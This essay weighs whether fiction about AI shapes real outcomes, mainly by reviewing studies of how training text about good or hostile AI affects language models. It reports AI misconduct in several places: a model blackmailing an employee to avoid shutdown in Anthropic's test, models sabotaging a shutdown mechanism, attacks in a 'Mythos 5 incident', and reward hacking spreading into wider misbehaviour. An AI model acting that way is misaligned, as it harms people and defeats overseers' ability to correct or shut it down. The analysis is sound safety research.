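By Szilard's account, the novel did not lead to the bomb. He said it had made a great impression on him, but he had taken it as fiction and had not wondered whether such things could happen. The novel had more influence on what he did next. When he applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, he knew from the novel what it could lead to, so he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In that respect the novel worked against the outcome it depicted, much as Lowry expects *The Terminator* to do.

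The bomb would very probably have come anyway. Szilard's patent did not describe one, and he did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. His first candidate, beryllium, cannot. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in late 1938 without his help, and physicists were soon discussing chain reactions in public. Szilard's five years of thinking about the problem did give him a head start, so if the novel helped to keep him at it, Wells may have brought the bomb slightly closer. But Wells had also taken his idea from science, so his novel, like "Deadline", shared a cause with the real bomb. In May 1914 a reviewer in Scientific American traced the novel's bomb to *The Interpretation of Radium*, a 1909 book by the chemist Frederick Soddy.

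### Space flight and computing

Fiction probably helped space flight more by building public support than by suggesting designs, since most of its designs were wrong. Taxpayers who had grown up with stories about the Moon may have been more willing to pay to go there. But the United States and the Soviet Union built large rockets to carry nuclear warheads, and each wanted to beat the other into space. Both motives would have existed without any novels. We can't measure how much the stories added, because there was only one Moon race and both countries in it had such stories.

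In *A Meta-Study and Content Analysis of Science Fiction in Computer Science Research*, Jordan (2019) searched a large library of engineering papers, found 1,647 computing publications that mention science fiction, and examined a random sample of 500. The mentions appeared mainly in opinion papers, most often as a source of inspiration. Films came up more often than books, and Asimov, *Star Trek* and *2001* were among the favorites. Jordan concluded that science fiction is a niche topic in computer science research as a whole.

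A researcher who mentions *Star Trek* may have got her idea from it, or she may have had the idea first and then looked for an example her readers would recognize. The search missed anyone who took an idea from a film and did not say so. The papers also do not show which inventions engineers would not have built without fiction. A pocket telephone is so useful that somebody would surely have made one even if Heinlein had never imagined it.

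### How much fiction the models learn from

A language model learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text, some of which comes from novels. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) describes BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels that OpenAI used to train its first GPT model. Google used BookCorpus and Wikipedia to train its BERT model. The paper also cites Alex Reisner's finding in The Atlantic that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction.

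That is a third of the books, not of all the text, which also includes web pages. Most novels also have no AI in them. But novels may have more influence than their numbers suggest when a model plays a villain, because the model has to produce a character. Roland and So compared a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia alone with one trained on Wikipedia and BookCorpus, and found that fiction particularly affects how a model produces characters.

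### Experiments that add or remove text about AI

The direct way to test whether text about AI changes a model's behavior is to train otherwise similar models on different text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far smaller than the leading models. They trained one version on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most text about AI, including passages about menacing machines such as HAL. For the others, they added documents in which an AI faces a serious choice and behaves badly or well. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

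They then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Some questions came from articles, and the added documents described similar situations. The rest came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of bad choices.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
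|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Badly behaved AI added only at the end | 74% | 68% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% |
| Well-behaved AI added only at the end | 1% | 1% |

A model choosing at random would pick the bad answer half the time, so the 51% in the third row is no worse than guessing. The same documents made no difference on the textbook questions. The fourth row is harder to dismiss, because documents added in a short extra stage at the end led the model to pick the bad answer well over half the time on both sets of questions.

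Tice and colleagues then trained the models to act as assistants. Without any special instructions about how to behave, the model originally trained on ordinary text made the bad choice 35% of the time. The model whose original training included documents about badly behaved AI throughout did so only 27% of the time, but when those documents were included only late in the original training, the rate was 45%. Such documents can therefore still affect a model's behavior after assistant training, though the researchers cannot yet explain why their timing matters so much.

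These results concern text about AI in general, so they are weaker evidence about fiction. The added documents included film plots and passages of science fiction, but also imitation research papers and news reports, and the filter removed serious discussion of AI as well as text about HAL. The researchers also tested fiction by itself. They rewrote public-domain novels to include a kindly AI, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn, but the models improved far less than with documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. Most of a novel describes scenery and other characters. If the same is true of stories about hostile AI, an article that explains how an AI might deceive its developers could influence a model more than *The Terminator* does.

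Larger models and longer training weaken the effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used the same documents to train models about the size of o4-mini, which were then trained to reason, without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models still differed in the expected order, but by less. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. In ordinary chats, the models that had read about good or bad AI behaved at least as well as one that had read neither, and on one test the bad examples helped more. The researchers suggest that reading about misbehavior may make it easier for a model to learn what to avoid.

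Documents can still affect what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical later training and found that they could adopt different values depending on the documents they had read first. But in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found this effect easy to undo. They trained a model on documents about a charter for dispatching trading ships, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favored the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favor profit over the charter, it followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed the charter in conversation. If stories work like the charter documents, a little contrary training may undo their effect,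 whether the stories are hostile or friendly.

### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

Anthropic has blamed text about evil AI for one of the best-known cases of models behaving badly. In 2025 the company tested models in a fictional workplace where they could read and send email. The emails showed that an employee planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs. Models from four other developers did so in 79% to 95% of runs, according to a chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic had deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals.

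In May 2026 Anthropic said on X that it believed the source of Claude's blackmail attempts was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*). Headlines narrowed this to fiction, as in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious than the post and says the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

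They considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behavior might have accidentally rewarded it, the habit might have spread from training meant to improve other abilities, or gaps in the safety training might have left the model to fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text. They favor the third. Most of the safety training at the time consisted of chats, while the test gave the model tools and left it to act alone. More reward-based training on smaller models reduced misbehavior, which counts against the first explanation. But that training was aimed at harmlessness, so it is a poor test of the second.

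According to them, the model treats the test as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaves as it predicts an AI in such a story would. To check this, they changed the AI's name in a related test about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when it was called Claude, and significantly more often under other names. This fits the idea that safety training had shaped a character called Claude more than it had shaped AI characters in general.

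They also trained a model on new stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. The stories totaled about 14 million tokens (words or parts of words). None was specifically about blackmail, but misbehavior fell significantly. Training on a larger collection of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on such stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, they added about 12,000 stories that showed psychological skills such as setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. Misbehavior fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

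Stories can evidently improve a model's behavior, but this does not show that other stories caused the bad behavior. Kutasov and colleagues never removed the stories about hostile AI from the training data, and a remedy can work without reversing the cause. Training on three million tokens of chats in which Claude advises people about ethical dilemmas brought misbehavior on the tests close to zero, yet nobody thinks a lack of such chats caused the blackmail.

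The explanation is convenient for Anthropic, since it puts the origin of the problem in other people's writing. But the company also blames its own training for failing to correct it. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public account, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. (Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, so their scores are less impressive than those of later models.)

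### How stories could change the probability

If models learn hostile behavior from stories, the stories make that behavior slightly more likely. In that case, the appearance of hostile AI in fiction is some evidence that real AI will be hostile, even for someone who has studied the arguments about goals and intelligence, unless those arguments already account for the training text.

Suppose that without stories about AI the probability of catastrophe would be 10%, and that hostile stories turn one in a hundred otherwise safe outcomes into a catastrophe. The probability then rises to 10.9%. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real effect. OpenAI's results suggest that the effect may be small after a model has had more training. Someone who arrived at 10% by watching how real models behave should not add the 0.9 points, because those models had already learned from the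 stories.

Stories about friendly AI work the same way, but make catastrophe less likely. If they prevented a tenth of the catastrophes in this example, the probability would fall from 10.9% to 9.8%. Developers can also produce these stories faster than novelists can write ones about hostile AI. Tice and colleagues had other models write nearly 15 million documents about good and bad AI for their experiment.

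The effect is limited to how an AI behaves. A model could learn from *The Terminator* that machines fight back when people try to switch them off, but reading about a superintelligence does not make a model superintelligent. Stories could therefore make an AI more likely to resist correction, but they do not support the premises that AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people or that people will be unable to regain control.

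### Imitation or goal-seeking

People often cite the blackmail test as evidence for instrumental convergence, because the model acted to avoid being shut down. If the model was imitating a story, the test is weaker evidence.

Suppose someone thinks it is 50% likely that goal-seeking by itself would lead such a model to resist replacement. The chance of blackmail in the test is 90% if it would and 10% if it would not, so seeing blackmail should raise her credence to 90%. Now suppose that imitation alone would produce blackmail in 80% of such tests. The two chances become 98% and 82%, and seeing blackmail should raise her credence only to 54%.

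Summerfield and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that many tests of scheming rely on elaborate fictional scenarios that encourage bad behavior, and so reveal little about how often it would happen elsewhere. They compare a model in such a test to an actor playing a gangster. The actor may be convincing, even when improvising, but this does not show that he would hurt anyone offstage.

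An AI that misbehaves because it is imitating fiction can still cause harm. A blackmail email does the same damage to the man who receives it even if the program that sent it was copying a thriller, and the AI risk claim covers loss of control for any reason, including imitation. Summerfield and colleagues answer a similar objection by saying that a model that schemes only because it is following instructions is much less worrying, since people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is true of a model that stops when told to, but it is less reassuring if a model takes on a villain's role that nobody asked it to play, especially when it has access to real systems.

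The cause still matters for predicting what more advanced models will do. If the cause is imitation, the problem should appear mostly in situations that resemble a story's plot, and better stories and training may remove it. If the cause is goal-seeking, the problem could return however pleasant the training text was, and it might get worse as models become better at pursuing goals.

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) lists four possible causes of such behavior: ambiguous instructions, role-play, habits learned from rewards (such as always finishing the task) and a real goal. In the paper's example, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism during a test, despite instructions in the prompt to allow the shutdown. A later investigation found that much of this sabotage came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to complete the task, so that part can be explained without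 assuming that the models were imitating film villains or wanted to survive.

One way to separate the explanations is to keep the conflict but change the story around it. Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If it wavers between the desserts as it does between finishing its work and shutting down, the story made the shutdown case seem menacing. Researchers could also keep the thriller plot but give the model nothing to gain from blackmail. A model that blackmails anyway is more likely to be following the plot than pursuing a goal.

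In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, the model attacked just as often when it had strong evidence that its victim was real, which counts against the idea that it misbehaved only because it thought the situation was fictional. But a habit of finishing the task would explain the attacks just as well as a wish for power would.

A more decisive experiment would train two capable models, one of them without any stories or articles about hostile AI, and then reward both for completing long tasks. If both began to resist being switched off, imitation of hostile AI could not be the whole explanation. The filtered model in Tice and colleagues' study does not settle this. It still made the bad choice on 31% of the article questions, but that is less often than chance, and it was a small model answering multiple-choice questions.

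The explanations can also work together. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to cheat for rewards began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers then trained models on documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and being bad, the wider misbehavior disappeared. One reading is that the models learned to cheat from the rewards but picked up the wider misbehavior from what they had read about cheats.
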